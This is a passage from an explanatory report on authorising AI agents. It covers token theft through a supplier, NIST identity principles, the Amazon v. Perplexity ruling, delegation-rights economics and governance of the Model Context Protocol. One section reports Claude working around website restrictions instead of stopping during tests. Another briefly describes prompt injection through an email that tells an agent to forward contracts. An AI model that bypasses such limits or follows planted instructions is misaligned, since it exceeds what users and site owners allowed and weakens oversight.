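Counting collections gives each one equal weight, whether it is a folder of old press releases or a folder of support cases containing passwords. A token that can only read an account also counts the same as one that can place a £20,000 order.

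The product also leaves out how likely a theft is and whether the losses happen together. Suppose each supplier has a 1% chance of a theft in any year. If 700 organisations use 700 separate suppliers that fail independently, about seven organisations lose data in a typical year. If they share one supplier, all 700 lose data about once a century, and none do in the other years. The long-run average is seven a year either way, but 700 victims at once would compete for the same few investigators, and one thief could search all their data for more keys. A large supplier can afford better security, though. If sharing a supplier halves the chance of a theft, the average falls to 3.5 a year, which some institutions might reasonably prefer despite the risk of all losing data at once.

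### The proposed repairs and what they cost

Many people give an agent their own login. If the supplies manager does this, the purchasing system records the agent's orders as hers. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, calls this common and recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that runs it. The purchasing system could then record that the agent placed an order on the manager's behalf. South and colleagues proposed a similar scheme in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They would extend OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for confirming identity, with credentials for agents, so that a service can check which agent is calling and who authorised it.

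Giving each agent its own identity creates administrative work. A hospital whose 500 office staff each had three agents would have 1,500 more identities to set up, review and remove when people leave. SC Media's *Why AI Agents Need an Identity Model, Not Just an API Key* describes the trade-off as more complicated credentials in exchange for finer control and clearer records. The task is harder for companies that serve the public, because they have little control over their customers' agents and may be unable to tell an agent from a customer if it uses the customer's login.

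Drift's separate identity did not prevent the theft. Drift had its own connection to each customer's Salesforce account, and the thief used it. But the separate connection made the damage easier to trace, because customers could search their logs for unusual activity on it.

Narrower permissions would have reduced the loss. The hospital's agent could receive a token that allows one order of up to £2,000 from one wholesaler within the next ten minutes. NIST points to an extension of OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests, which can express such limits, but they are difficult to know in advance. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST paper requesting public comment, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. If the chosen wholesaler has run out of tubing,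 the agent must either stop and request a new token or have a broader one from the start.

Short token lifetimes also make agents depend on the service that renews the tokens. If that service is down for two hours, every agent with a one-hour token stops working.

Another OAuth extension, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties a token to a secret cryptographic key that the rightful holder never sends out. A thief who finds only the token, perhaps in a log file, cannot use it. The protection is weaker if the thief breaks into the supplier's servers, as happened with Drift, because the key may be there too.

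These limits don't stop someone who can forge tokens. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign hackers used a stolen signing key to create tokens for government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. The September guidance therefore recommends that cloud providers protect signing keys and that customers review permissions and configure their services properly. Both sides must cooperate to revoke access and investigate thefts. Mascellino notes that the guidance is voluntary and does not cover the wider risks of agents.

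Asking a person to approve an agent's actions is hard to do well. If the hospital's agent takes 300 steps a day and each request takes 20 seconds to read, someone spends 100 minutes a day reading requests. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" without thinking so that the work can continue. One remedy is to approve a whole plan in advance. Another is to ask only about consequential acts, such as orders above £2,000 or messages to outsiders, though someone then has to decide which acts qualify.

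The system that holds the records has to enforce approval itself, for example by blocking any export of more than 1,000 customer records until an administrator approves it. An approval button inside Drift would not have stopped this theft, because the thief used the tokens without going through Drift. AuthZEN, a specification from the OpenID Foundation, could help by giving software a standard way to check with a separate policy service whether an action is allowed. A hospital could then keep one set of rules for many systems.

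Customers also need logs they can read without the supplier's help. The software company Elastic used Drift and received no notice that the theft had affected it, but investigated anyway. It found that its Salesforce records were safe and that the theft had exposed one email account. Larsen and colleagues report that the thief deleted some traces of the exports but the logs survived. If the supplier kept the only logs, an intruder in its systems might be able to change them, and customers would have to wait for the supplier to tell them what had happened.

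Institutions that keep logs have to pay for storage and for people who can read them. The logs can also be sensitive, since a hospital's search history might include patients' names. A group of small colleges could pay one company to monitor all their logs, but that company would be another supplier with access to many institutions.

NIST's most recent proposals combine these fixes. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* describes ten design principles that the agency published on 27 October 2026. The principles include distinct agent identities, minimal and revocable access, human involvement when the stakes are higher, and a record of actions that the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

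The specialists who answered NIST's request for comments disagree about how to close the gap. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity work, said at an autumn conference that more of them want to adapt existing standards than replace them, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. The Drift theft supports adapting them, at least at first, because it involved stolen tokens and a supplier that held many of them, and institutions can already use partial remedies for these old problems. The case for new standards is stronger for agents that choose their own tools or pass work to other agents, because a permission that suited the start of a task may not suit what the agent is doing an hour later.

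### When the agent itself misuses its authority

In the Drift case, an outsider used authority that customers had given to an agent. An agent can also use its legitimate access to do something its user never wanted, or seek access nobody gave it. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on the real websites of outside organisations, including US government agencies (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic considered the impact minimal and attributed most cases to Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping, but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

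Some repairs address only one of these dangers. Tying a token to a secret key can stop a thief, but not an agent that holds both the token and the key. Narrow permissions help against both dangers, as do approvals that the system of record enforces.

*Prompt injection* falls between theft and misuse, because the attacker exploits the agent's authority without obtaining its token. The attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email telling it to forward the hospital's contracts to an outside address. If the agent's token allows it to read mail but not send it, the mail system will block the forwarding even if the agent follows the instruction. The agent might still pass the contracts on through another system if it holds a token for one, so the hospital has to consider all the agent's permissions together.

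These technical permissions cover what an agent can do in accounts its user controls, but not whether a website's owner has to let the agent in.

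## Whether a user may send an agent: Amazon v. Perplexity

Drift entered its customers' accounts with tokens that Salesforce and Google had issued. Other agents use an ordinary browser and the user's existing login to visit websites whose owners haven't agreed to the access. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent of this kind. According to The Indian Express, the case led to the first ruling by a US federal appeals court on whether AI agents may lawfully use a website on behalf of its customers.

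### An agent without a label

In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can search an online store and place orders. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store. Amazon repeated this after the Assistant began shopping there.

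When a browser requests a page, it sends a short line of text, the *user-agent string*, which normally names the software making the request. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal when a customer had turned on the Assistant. Such a string would have let Amazon block the Assistant while still serving people who shopped without it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

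Amazon traces the conflict to November 2024. It claims that an earlier Perplexity tool, "Buy with Pro", placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, according to Retail Insight Network. On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer told Perplexity to stop its agents from covertly entering Amazon's store (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Perplexity responded that Amazon did not believe in "your right to hire labor", CX Dive reports.

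On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop using the agent to shop on Amazon while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). She had earlier called the decision close. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* explains that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case, to conclude that Amazon's written demand ended any right of access Perplexity could claim through its users. Chesney refused Perplexity's request that Amazon post a $1 billion bond against Perplexity's possible losses, according to PPC Land. Her order never took effect because the appeals court paused it a week later pending appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges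 Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### The path of the data

Suppose a customer asks the Assistant to find a kettle on Amazon.

1. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon's servers and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers work out the next step and send an instruction back to the customer's computer.
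4. The browser carries out the step, which may send another request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers exchange data with the customer's computer, which exchanges data with Amazon. No data passes directly between the two companies. Smith took the clearest description of this from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), which supports Perplexity, and noted that both companies described the system the same way.

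Perplexity compared its Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that Safari only displays pages, whereas Perplexity's servers determine what the Assistant does next. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung offered another comparison, quoted by Stockopedia, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers.

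### Who "accessed" Amazon

Under the part of the CFAA at issue, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond its authorisation, and thereby obtained information. It must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. On 4 August 2026 a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel lifted Chesney's order because Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed anything.

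Smith, writing for the panel, started from a Supreme Court ruling that access means entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a folder. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this, a word that covers people and companies. The Assistant is a tool and cannot break the law itself, so the court had to decide who was using it to enter Amazon's computers, and it held that the customer was. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but that alone did not amount to entry.

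A rule for interpreting criminal laws supported this result. Courts resolve real ambiguities in such laws against liability, even in civil cases, and the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute. If Perplexity were violating it, customers who asked Perplexity to buy something on Amazon might be helping to commit a federal crime. Smith thought it unlikely that Congress had intended this.

The argument about customers is more convincing than the one about access. If a thief remotely used someone's laptop to get into a bank's computers, few people would say that only the laptop's owner had accessed them. Comet differs mainly because the customer holds the account and asked Comet to act. The customer's request therefore seems to matter at least as much as the route the data takes. The court did not say in its opinion whether either would be enough alone.

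It also leaves *Power Ventures* in force. In that case, the same appeals court held a company liable because it kept causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though users had agreed to the messages. Smith distinguished the case partly because the court had assumed, without discussion, that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers. A future court could still apply *Power Ventures* to an agent whose supplier connects directly to a website.

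### Contracts, blocks and a second complaint

The ruling lifted an order against Perplexity, but it did not give customers a right to send agents or require Amazon to let the Assistant in. In a footnote, the court said that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. It also left open claims for other legal wrongs, and the possibility that a supplier could control an agent so closely that the supplier itself gains entry.

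According to an analysis in National Law Review, the result might be different if, for example, the supplier's own servers connected to the website or the supplier held the customer's login details. It might also be different if the agent acted without a specific instruction or got around a technical barrier.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, 2026). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

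Amazon then turned to contract law and technical blocking. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, on the evening of 20 September. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message that an unauthorised agent was breaking the conditions they had accepted. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of giving the appeals court an account that was inconsistent with data from its own servers. If the data took a different path from the one described in August, the ruling would lose much of its factual basis.

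The judge has since let part of Amazon's case go ahead. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable, according to Eslinger (2026) in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*. On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that the judge had cut some of the amended lawsuit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to continue. The August opinion describes a browser running on the user's own machine, so a court might decide differently about a mobile version that worked another way.

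### A hospital buyer in a wholesaler's portal

The invented hospital's supplies manager might use a similar agent to order infusion tubing from a wholesaler's website. She could run it in a browser on her office computer, as with Comet, or use a hosted service that runs the agent and its browser on the agent supplier's servers. The table assumes that the Ninth Circuit's reading of US law applies.

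| | Browser on her computer | Hosted service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What connects to the wholesaler | The hospital's computer | The agent supplier's server |
| Where the login is | In her browser | Often on the agent supplier's server |
| Who accesses the portal under the CFAA | Probably the manager | Unsettled, possibly the agent supplier |
| Whether the portal's terms can forbid agents | Yes | Yes |

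The wholesaler might receive the same order at the same price either way. A standing instruction makes the hosted case harder. If the manager tells the service in January to reorder whenever stock falls below 200 boxes, and the service logs in to place an order at 3 a.m. in June, she asked for that order, but only in general terms.

This gives suppliers a legal reason to run agents in the user's local browser, even where a hosted service would be safer. An agent in the manager's browser may be able to reach every site she has logged in to, including the hospital's mail and accounts. A hosted agent could instead hold an access token limited to one wholesaler and one order.

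Under either design, the hospital could breach its contract with the wholesaler. If the portal's terms ban agents, the wholesaler could close the hospital's account and the tubing would not be delivered, even if the hospital could show that using the agent broke no hacking law. The hospital should therefore check the terms before the manager sends an agent to the portal.

### Security, fraud and investment against choice

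Amazon says that agents endanger customers' accounts. It accuses Muse of failing to identify itself, scraping account data and apparently storing customers' login details. According to Constantin, Meta responds that secure storage lets Muse use passwords and payment methods without seeing them. The Drift theft of tokens showed that the concern is reasonable, but Amazon's evidence against Perplexity was weak. Smith noted that only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon.

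Automated shopping can also make fraud harder to detect. A shop may look for stolen accounts by watching for behaviour no human customer would show, but that behaviour is no longer suspicious if millions of honest customers use agents. Agents that identify themselves would solve part of this problem.

The cost of serving agents is another objection. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026), which favours agents' access, reports that, according to platforms, a single request to an agent can generate 20 times as much traffic as a human visit. But it also cites an estimate that programs collecting training data produced up to 32 times as much traffic as agents working for users in 2025. A website can therefore avoid most of this automated traffic by blocking the collectors, if it can tell them apart from the agents.

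Platforms have also invested money that they hope to earn back. Amazon built the store and pays for the servers, and US competition law generally does not require a company to help its rivals. Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS. An agent may ignore the advertisements, which is why Perplexity called the lawsuit an attempt to keep out shoppers without "eyeballs". If Amazon lost advertising revenue, it could raise prices or fees elsewhere, and customers who shop for themselves might end up paying for those who send agents.

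Supporters of agents argue that a person who is allowed to compare 40 kettles by hand should be able to have software do it. Pattison and colleagues point out that the law has long protected screen readers and ad blockers, which also change how people use a website without its owner's help. They add that agents could challenge unfair charges or read contract terms that nobody has time to read, giving ordinary customers some of the help that wealthy people get from lawyers and assistants.

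Amazon also argued that the Assistant may not find customers the best price or product. There is some support for this in the shopping experiments described earlier, in which agents favoured products because of their position on the page. But the customer bears most of that loss and can stop using a bad agent, so the risk is a better reason to warn customers than to forbid the agent.

### Agents that serve the platform or the user

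Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar distinguished in 2025 between *platform agents*, which act in the interests of the platform that provides them, and *agent advocates*, which act for the user. The paper by Pattison and colleagues, which Kolt and Lazar co-wrote, takes up this distinction. If the wholesaler's own assistant recommends the tubing with the highest profit margin, it is acting as a platform agent. An agent advocate would compare all six wholesalers the hospital could use and might tell the manager not to buy from this one.

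Pattison and colleagues fear that platforms will block outside agents to push customers towards their own. Amazon launched agentic products in 2025, so it has a commercial reason to do this, whatever its other reasons for blocking Comet and Muse. But the distinction is about an agent's loyalty, and an outside supplier's agent can be disloyal too. An agent that charged wholesalers for recommendations would not be an advocate, even if the hospital had chosen it freely.

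### What the delegation model shows

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, treat the question as an economic one. Existing rules cover who owns a website's servers, who may have an account and what data a customer may take elsewhere, but usually not whether the customer must operate the account in person. Zhang and Xu call this the *delegation gap*.

They propose to fill it with a *delegation right*, which would let account holders authorise software to do what they may already do themselves. The agent would act in the user's name and within the user's own permissions, and the user could withdraw the authority at any time. The right would cover only the means of using the account, so it would not allow an agent to bypass security checks or exceed traffic limits, or entitle it to a special interface.

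In Zhang and Xu's model, a user, an agent supplier and a platform each first make an investment that is useful mainly within their three-way relationship. The user sets up tasks, the supplier adapts the agent to the website, and the platform builds systems for payment and fraud prevention. The three then bargain over the gains, which Zhang and Xu divide using the Shapley value. This gives each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the three could join.

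Let *V* be the value when all three cooperate, after subtracting the harm from automation. Let *v* with two letters be what a pair can achieve without the third party, so *v*ᵤₐ is the value for the user and agent supplier, *v*ᵤₚ for the user and platform, and *v*ₐₚ for the agent supplier and platform. The shares are:

- User: (2*V* + *v*ᵤₐ + *v*ᵤₚ − 2*v*ₐₚ) / 6
- Agent supplier: (2*V* + *v*ᵤₐ + *v*ₐₚ − 2*v*ᵤₚ) / 6
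- Platform: (2*V* + *v*ᵤₚ + *v*ₐₚ − 2*v*ᵤₐ) / 6

Suppose the hospital, its agent's supplier and a wholesaler can together create £90,000 of value a year, and the wholesaler can create £30,000 with either of the other two alone. If the wholesaler may refuse agents, the hospital and the agent supplier can create nothing without it, and they get £25,000 each while the wholesaler gets £40,000. If the hospital has a right to delegate, and this lets it and the agent supplier create £30,000 without the wholesaler, all three get £30,000.

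The total stays the same here because the investments are fixed. In the full model, the shares affect how much each party invests. If the wholesaler can lock the agent out after the others have invested, it can demand a larger share. The others expect this and invest less, a problem economists call *hold-up*. Zhang and Xu prove that users and agent suppliers invest at least as much when users control delegation, provided that each party's investment makes the others' more productive and some technical conditions hold.

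User control doesn't solve the safety problem. The agent supplier pays the whole cost of making its agent safer but receives only a third of the benefit under the formula, so it will generally invest too little in safety. Zhang and Xu therefore recommend *certified delegation*. A platform could not refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent met a standard covering matters such as authorisation, records of its actions, traffic limits and data use, but it could still exclude an agent that failed the standard.

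The hold-up argument is persuasive, but the model doesn't establish enough about danger to support the recommendation. In its equations, harm falls as the agent supplier invests more. Since the supplier invests at least as much under user control as under platform control, predicted harm is no higher under user control. The concern that open access would be more dangerous comes from the discussion around the model. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that they use a single variable for both an agent's ability and its safety, so the model cannot separate the two.

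They also suggest that platform control is better where the platform's own systems and risks to outsiders matter most. Their formal result assumes rather than proves that the better regime changes at some point. Certification does better in their simulations, but these use illustrative values that they do not present as estimates for any real dispute.

The paper's comparison between shopping and messaging is useful even without the equations. A shopping agent mostly handles its own user's choices, while an agent in a messaging account also reads messages from people who never agreed to that. A hospital therefore has reason to be more cautious about an agent in its staff chat than about one in a wholesaler's catalogue.

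### Rules for entry

Pattison and colleagues argue that society should settle these questions openly, because platforms and AI companies are now settling them through secret blocking, evasion and lawsuits. They propose three principles. Users should normally be able to use a service through an agent they have authorised. Platforms should disclose how they treat agents, and agents should identify themselves and show that a user has authorised them. Platforms should restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm, using the least restrictive measure that works.

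The last principle would allow a shop to slow down an agent that overloads its servers, but not to ban all agents because they might. It would also let some communities keep agents out. In March 2026, volunteers at Wikipedia banned an AI agent that had been editing and creating pages. Pattison and colleagues accept the ban as reasonable, since many such agents could overwhelm the people who check the encyclopedia.

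Both companies in the Amazon case fell short of these proposals, because Perplexity's agent did not identify itself and Amazon wanted to refuse it however it behaved. An agent that identifies itself is easy for a website to block, so its supplier has a reason to hide it, and hidden agents give websites a reason to distrust all agents. A duty to identify agents will therefore work better if websites must also have a good reason for turning one away and state it.

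Pattison and colleagues see disclosure as the most realistic first step. If a company sells its service as fully accessible but secretly blocks or slows users' agents, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, might treat that as deceptive. A wider right to use agents would probably need a new law. Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of an AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026, which Pattison and colleagues describe as very close to their own work.

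Pattison and colleagues are less convincing on advertising. They argue that protecting it may not justify blocking agents, because people can already use ad blockers, and that agents could make small payments for content instead. But nobody knows whether such payments would replace the lost revenue. They also accept that platforms could restrict agents because of costs, and this exception may become the main loophole in their proposal.

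### Where the power would go

Each of the hospital's six possible wholesalers now decides what buyers see in its own portal. If all six had to admit the hospital's agent, none could easily prevent a comparison with the others, and the hospital could bargain harder. But one company's software would then rank all six. That company could adjust its agent's bias towards certain positions on a page, or sell better placement, and so influence the whole market in a way that no single wholesaler can now.

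The agent's supplier may also learn a great deal about users. Pattison and colleagues argue that a website has less reason to exclude an agent than to exclude a friend who borrows an account, because the agent gains no private benefit from the visit. The software itself gains nothing, but its supplier can profit from fees and data. A lawsuit filed on 27 November 2026 alleges that Comet sent Perplexity the full addresses of pages that users visited, even after they had turned off access to their browsing history. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* notes that no court has ruled on the claims. Page addresses could reveal which products a hospital's buyers were considering.

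Certification could increase concentration. If an annual audit cost £200,000, Meta could easily pay for it, but a university that had built its own agent might not be able to. Cheaper checks for agents with narrow permissions would help, as would a certifier that neither the platforms nor the agent suppliers control.

A right to delegate would weaken the websites' hold over their customers. Whether that power is spread out or concentrated elsewhere depends mostly on how easily users can change agents. To switch easily, the hospital would need to take its instructions, order history and spending limits with it, and the wholesalers would have to admit the new agent on the same terms. Otherwise, much of the power would move to the agent's supplier. Even if the hospital switches, the new agent may run on the same foundation model and rank the wholesalers in much the same way.

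Unlike an ordinary Amazon customer, an institution can often negotiate with its suppliers. When the hospital renews its contract with a wholesaler, it can ask for permission to use any agent that identifies itself and stays within an agreed spending limit. It can also ask for notice before the wholesaler blocks an agent, much as the university might ask for notice of changes to Slack's terms.

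## Who writes the common protocol: the Model Context Protocol

Perplexity's agent shopped at Amazon by reading screenshots of pages made for people. A company that wants to admit agents can instead give them a list of commands its systems accept. The leading assistants now read such lists through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard that Slack used to let outside agents search its customers' messages. The specification sets out how a company offers commands and how an agent gets permission to use them, so its writers influence every assistant and system that MCP connects.

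### One order through the protocol

MCP divides the work between a *host*, *clients* and *servers*. At the invented hospital, the host is the supplies manager's assistant. The wholesaler runs a server, a program through which agents reach its ordering system. The host creates a separate client for each server it uses.

Suppose the manager asks for 400 boxes of infusion tubing.

1. The client asks the wholesaler's server for its *tools*, the commands an agent can use. The server refuses because the client has no access token, and tells it where to get one.
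2. The manager signs in and consents to stock queries. The client receives a token that works only for this server.
3. The client asks again. The server returns two tools, one for checking stock and one for placing orders, each with a description and the details it needs.
4. The model picks the stock tool. The client sends the product and quantity, and the server replies that 620 boxes are available.
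5. The model picks the order tool. The server refuses because the token doesn't cover orders, and names the missing permission. The manager consents, the client repeats the request with a new token, and the server returns an order number.

If the model requests delivery on a past date, the server can return an explanation so the model can correct the date and try again. *Tools* (2026), part of the current Model Context Protocol specification, also lets a server pause a request to ask for more information, such as the manager's confirmation.

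The Model Context Protocol project describes a design in which the host keeps the full conversation and controls consent, while each server receives only the context it needs. The wholesaler therefore shouldn't learn that the assistant has asked a rival for prices, but the assistant's supplier may be able to see both requests.

### What the specification leaves to suppliers

The specification distinguishes requirements from recommendations, which developers can depart from.

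| Required | Recommended | Left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Servers control access and limit the rate of requests | A person can refuse any use of a tool | Whether to use MCP's authorisation system at all |
| Servers that use authorisation accept only tokens issued for them | The assistant asks for confirmation before sensitive operations | How the assistant asks |
| Clients distrust a server's labels for how its tools behave, unless they trust the server | The assistant keeps a log of tool use | Which servers an assistant will connect to |

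Two suppliers can therefore both follow the specification even if one supplier's assistant shows the manager each order and waits for approval, while the other's places orders without asking.

Defaults can also widen an agent's permissions. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a server that refuses a client without a token should name the permissions the request needs. If it doesn't, the client should ask for every permission on the server's published list. If the wholesaler's list covers checking stock, placing orders and changing the delivery address, a manager who wants only a stock figure may be asked to approve all three. The list is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic use, but the wholesaler is responsible for keeping it that short. A client that later needs another permission should normally request the earlier ones again too, so an agent's authority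 tends to grow until somebody revokes it.

Under the protocol, servers should return their tools in the same order each time so that assistants can store the list and save computation. If the hospital's model has a position bias like those in the purchasing experiments, this fixed order could favour the same tool on every request.

According to Descope, which sells identity software, an official extension to the protocol lets employers use their identity systems to set which assistants can reach which servers for which users, instead of showing each user a consent screen. This reduces the consent fatigue that NIST warned about, but one administrator's mistake could give an agent access to every buyer's account.

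### From Anthropic's project to a foundation

MCP began as an internal project at Anthropic, which published it in November 2024. Within a year, Microsoft Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT had adopted it, and developers had published more than 10,000 servers, according to the Linux Foundation (2025), a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects.

On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation announced that Anthropic was donating MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation. Block, a payments company, contributed an agent called goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents. CDO Magazine reports that the new foundation is a directed fund, which means that members pay into it for a particular purpose. It has since taken in Agent2Agent, a protocol that agents use to communicate with one another, so it now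 hosts more of the layer's common standards.

The current version of MCP came out on 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported that developers were downloading its main software kits almost half a billion times a month. This indicates heavy use but not the number of users, because automated systems can download the same kit repeatedly. The release also shows how much work a change to a common protocol can create. To let any of a company's computers answer any request, it removed *sessions*, which had let a server remember a client between requests. Developers whose servers relied on sessions had to rewrite parts of their code to support the new version.

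### Who decides a change

The Model Context Protocol project's rules have individuals make technical decisions and reserve no seats for companies. Six Core Maintainers and two Lead Maintainers direct the specification. The Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, hold the role for life. They can veto any decision and appoint or remove Core Maintainers.

The two people who hold the final veto over MCP both work for Anthropic, its original owner. Only they can propose amendments to the governance rules, and each amendment also needs the support of two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and the approval of a Linux Foundation company. The appointment of Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services (AWS) as a Core Maintainer brings in another company's perspective, and Builder Daily (2026), a technology news site, called it a sign of neutrality, but the two Anthropic employees keep the final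 veto.

Suppose a hospital's IT specialist wants the specification to require a person's approval for every purchase. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, she would write a Specification Enhancement Proposal and persuade one of the project's working groups to sponsor it. She would also need a working prototype. Unless she had already become a project member, which takes at least two or three months of contributions, someone else would have to submit the proposal for her. If no group sponsored it within 180 days, the project would close it, though she could revive it later.

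If her proposal found a sponsor, it would go to the Core Maintainers, who meet every two weeks and can accept it, reject it or return it with comments. If they accepted it, she would still have to finish the text and a reference implementation, and someone would have to write a test that checks whether software follows the new rule. If they rejected it, she could revise it or write a competing proposal. The process requires no membership fee, but it takes far more time than most hospitals could spare for a single rule.

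### What membership fees buy

Platinum members get a guaranteed seat on the foundation's Governing Board and direct input on strategy, policy and the approval of new projects, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's membership terms. Platinum membership costs $350,000 for companies already in the Linux Foundation, and all eight places are taken. Gold members pay $200,000 and together elect one representative to the board. Universities, government bodies and non-profit organisations can join free if the foundation approves them, but they get no vote and no board representation.

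The Agentic AI Foundation's Platinum members are AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The foundation's *Governing Board* lists people from all of them except Block, and a Shopify executive who represents the Gold members. David Nalley of AWS chairs the board. A Technical Committee, with one seat for each Platinum member, reviews projects that want to join the foundation. The foundation names Anthropic's representative as the committee's chair and Microsoft's as co-chair.

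| Decision | Who makes it |
| --- | --- |
| Changes to MCP's specification | Core Maintainers, subject to the Lead Maintainers' veto |
| The foundation's budget, strategy and membership criteria | Governing Board |
| Which new projects the foundation accepts | Technical Committee, then the Governing Board |
| Which servers a hosted assistant can use | The assistant's supplier |

Other Linux Foundation funds divide responsibility in a similar way. Under the charter of LF Edge (2021), a fund for software that runs close to its users, a board manages the fund and each technical project follows its own charter.

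Paying the Platinum fee therefore doesn't give a company a vote on MCP's specification. Platinum members still have informal influence, because at least five of the eight Lead and Core Maintainers work for them. One of these maintainers, OpenAI's Nick Cooper, also sits on the Governing Board.

### Four earlier technologies

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), of the University of Michigan, argue in *Agentic AI* that this arrangement resembles earlier ones in which users lost control. They compared four older technologies that promised to act for users: ad blockers, recommender systems, robo-advisers (automated investment services) and spam filters. They chose well-studied cases with different outcomes, from lasting community control to complete control by platforms.

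Gamba and colleagues distinguish three dimensions of control: what an agent runs on, what it can know and what it aims to achieve. For an ad blocker, these are the browser's interface for extensions, the list of known advertising addresses and the definition of an unacceptable advert. Companies often settle such questions through technical standards and defaults, which makes the answers no longer look like choices anyone could dispute. They call this *depoliticization*.

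They use the four histories to derive three conditions under which users can still organise to contest decisions. Outsiders must be able to observe enough to build shared knowledge without the platform's help, and they need infrastructure outside the platform's control on which to use that knowledge. They also need a formal way to challenge decisions.

| Technology | Outsiders can observe | Independent infrastructure | Formal way to challenge |
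| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ad blockers | Yes | Yes on Firefox, reduced on Chrome | Yes for community lists, no for Chrome's standards |
| Recommender systems | Never | Never | Never |
| Robo-advisers | After regulation | Never | Through regulators |
| Spam filters | At first | At first, later not enough | At first |

Ad blockers provide the clearest comparison. Volunteers maintain EasyList, a public list of advertising addresses and page elements that anyone can copy and change. Chrome's old extension interface let a blocker inspect and cancel each request as the browser made it. In 2019 Google announced a replacement that requires extensions to submit their rules in advance and limits how many can be active. Google's reasons were security and speed, and speed was a real concern, since about 90% of EasyList's rules for blocking requests went unused in typical browsing. But uBlock Origin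 still works in full on Firefox, which kept the old interface, and not on Chrome. The same public lists are available for both browsers, so the difference comes from the interface.

YouTube ran its recommendations on its own servers from the start. Around 2011 it stopped optimising mainly for clicks and began to favour the time people spent watching. Watch time may have measured satisfaction better, and it also helped sell advertising. Outsiders could rearrange the videos YouTube showed them, but could not see which others it had considered.

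Robo-advisers ask customers about their savings goals and attitude to risk, then choose investments for them. From 2018, European rules required firms to disclose more about how they classified customers. Audits found that some questions had no effect on the result, and that firms could give very different investments to customers with the same risk label. Gamba and colleagues conclude that firms had moved their commercial choices into questionnaire design and the default funds, where the rules had less effect.

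### How inboxes improved while outsiders lost their say

Volunteers in the 1990s built blocklists, shared databases of internet addresses that sent spam. Some lists unfairly blocked whole ranges of addresses, including those of innocent senders, but a blocked sender could contest its listing. A clinic whose appointment reminders stopped arriving, for example, could find its entry, read the criteria for listing and ask the volunteers to remove it. If they refused, it could argue its case in public, and any mail operator could stop using the list.

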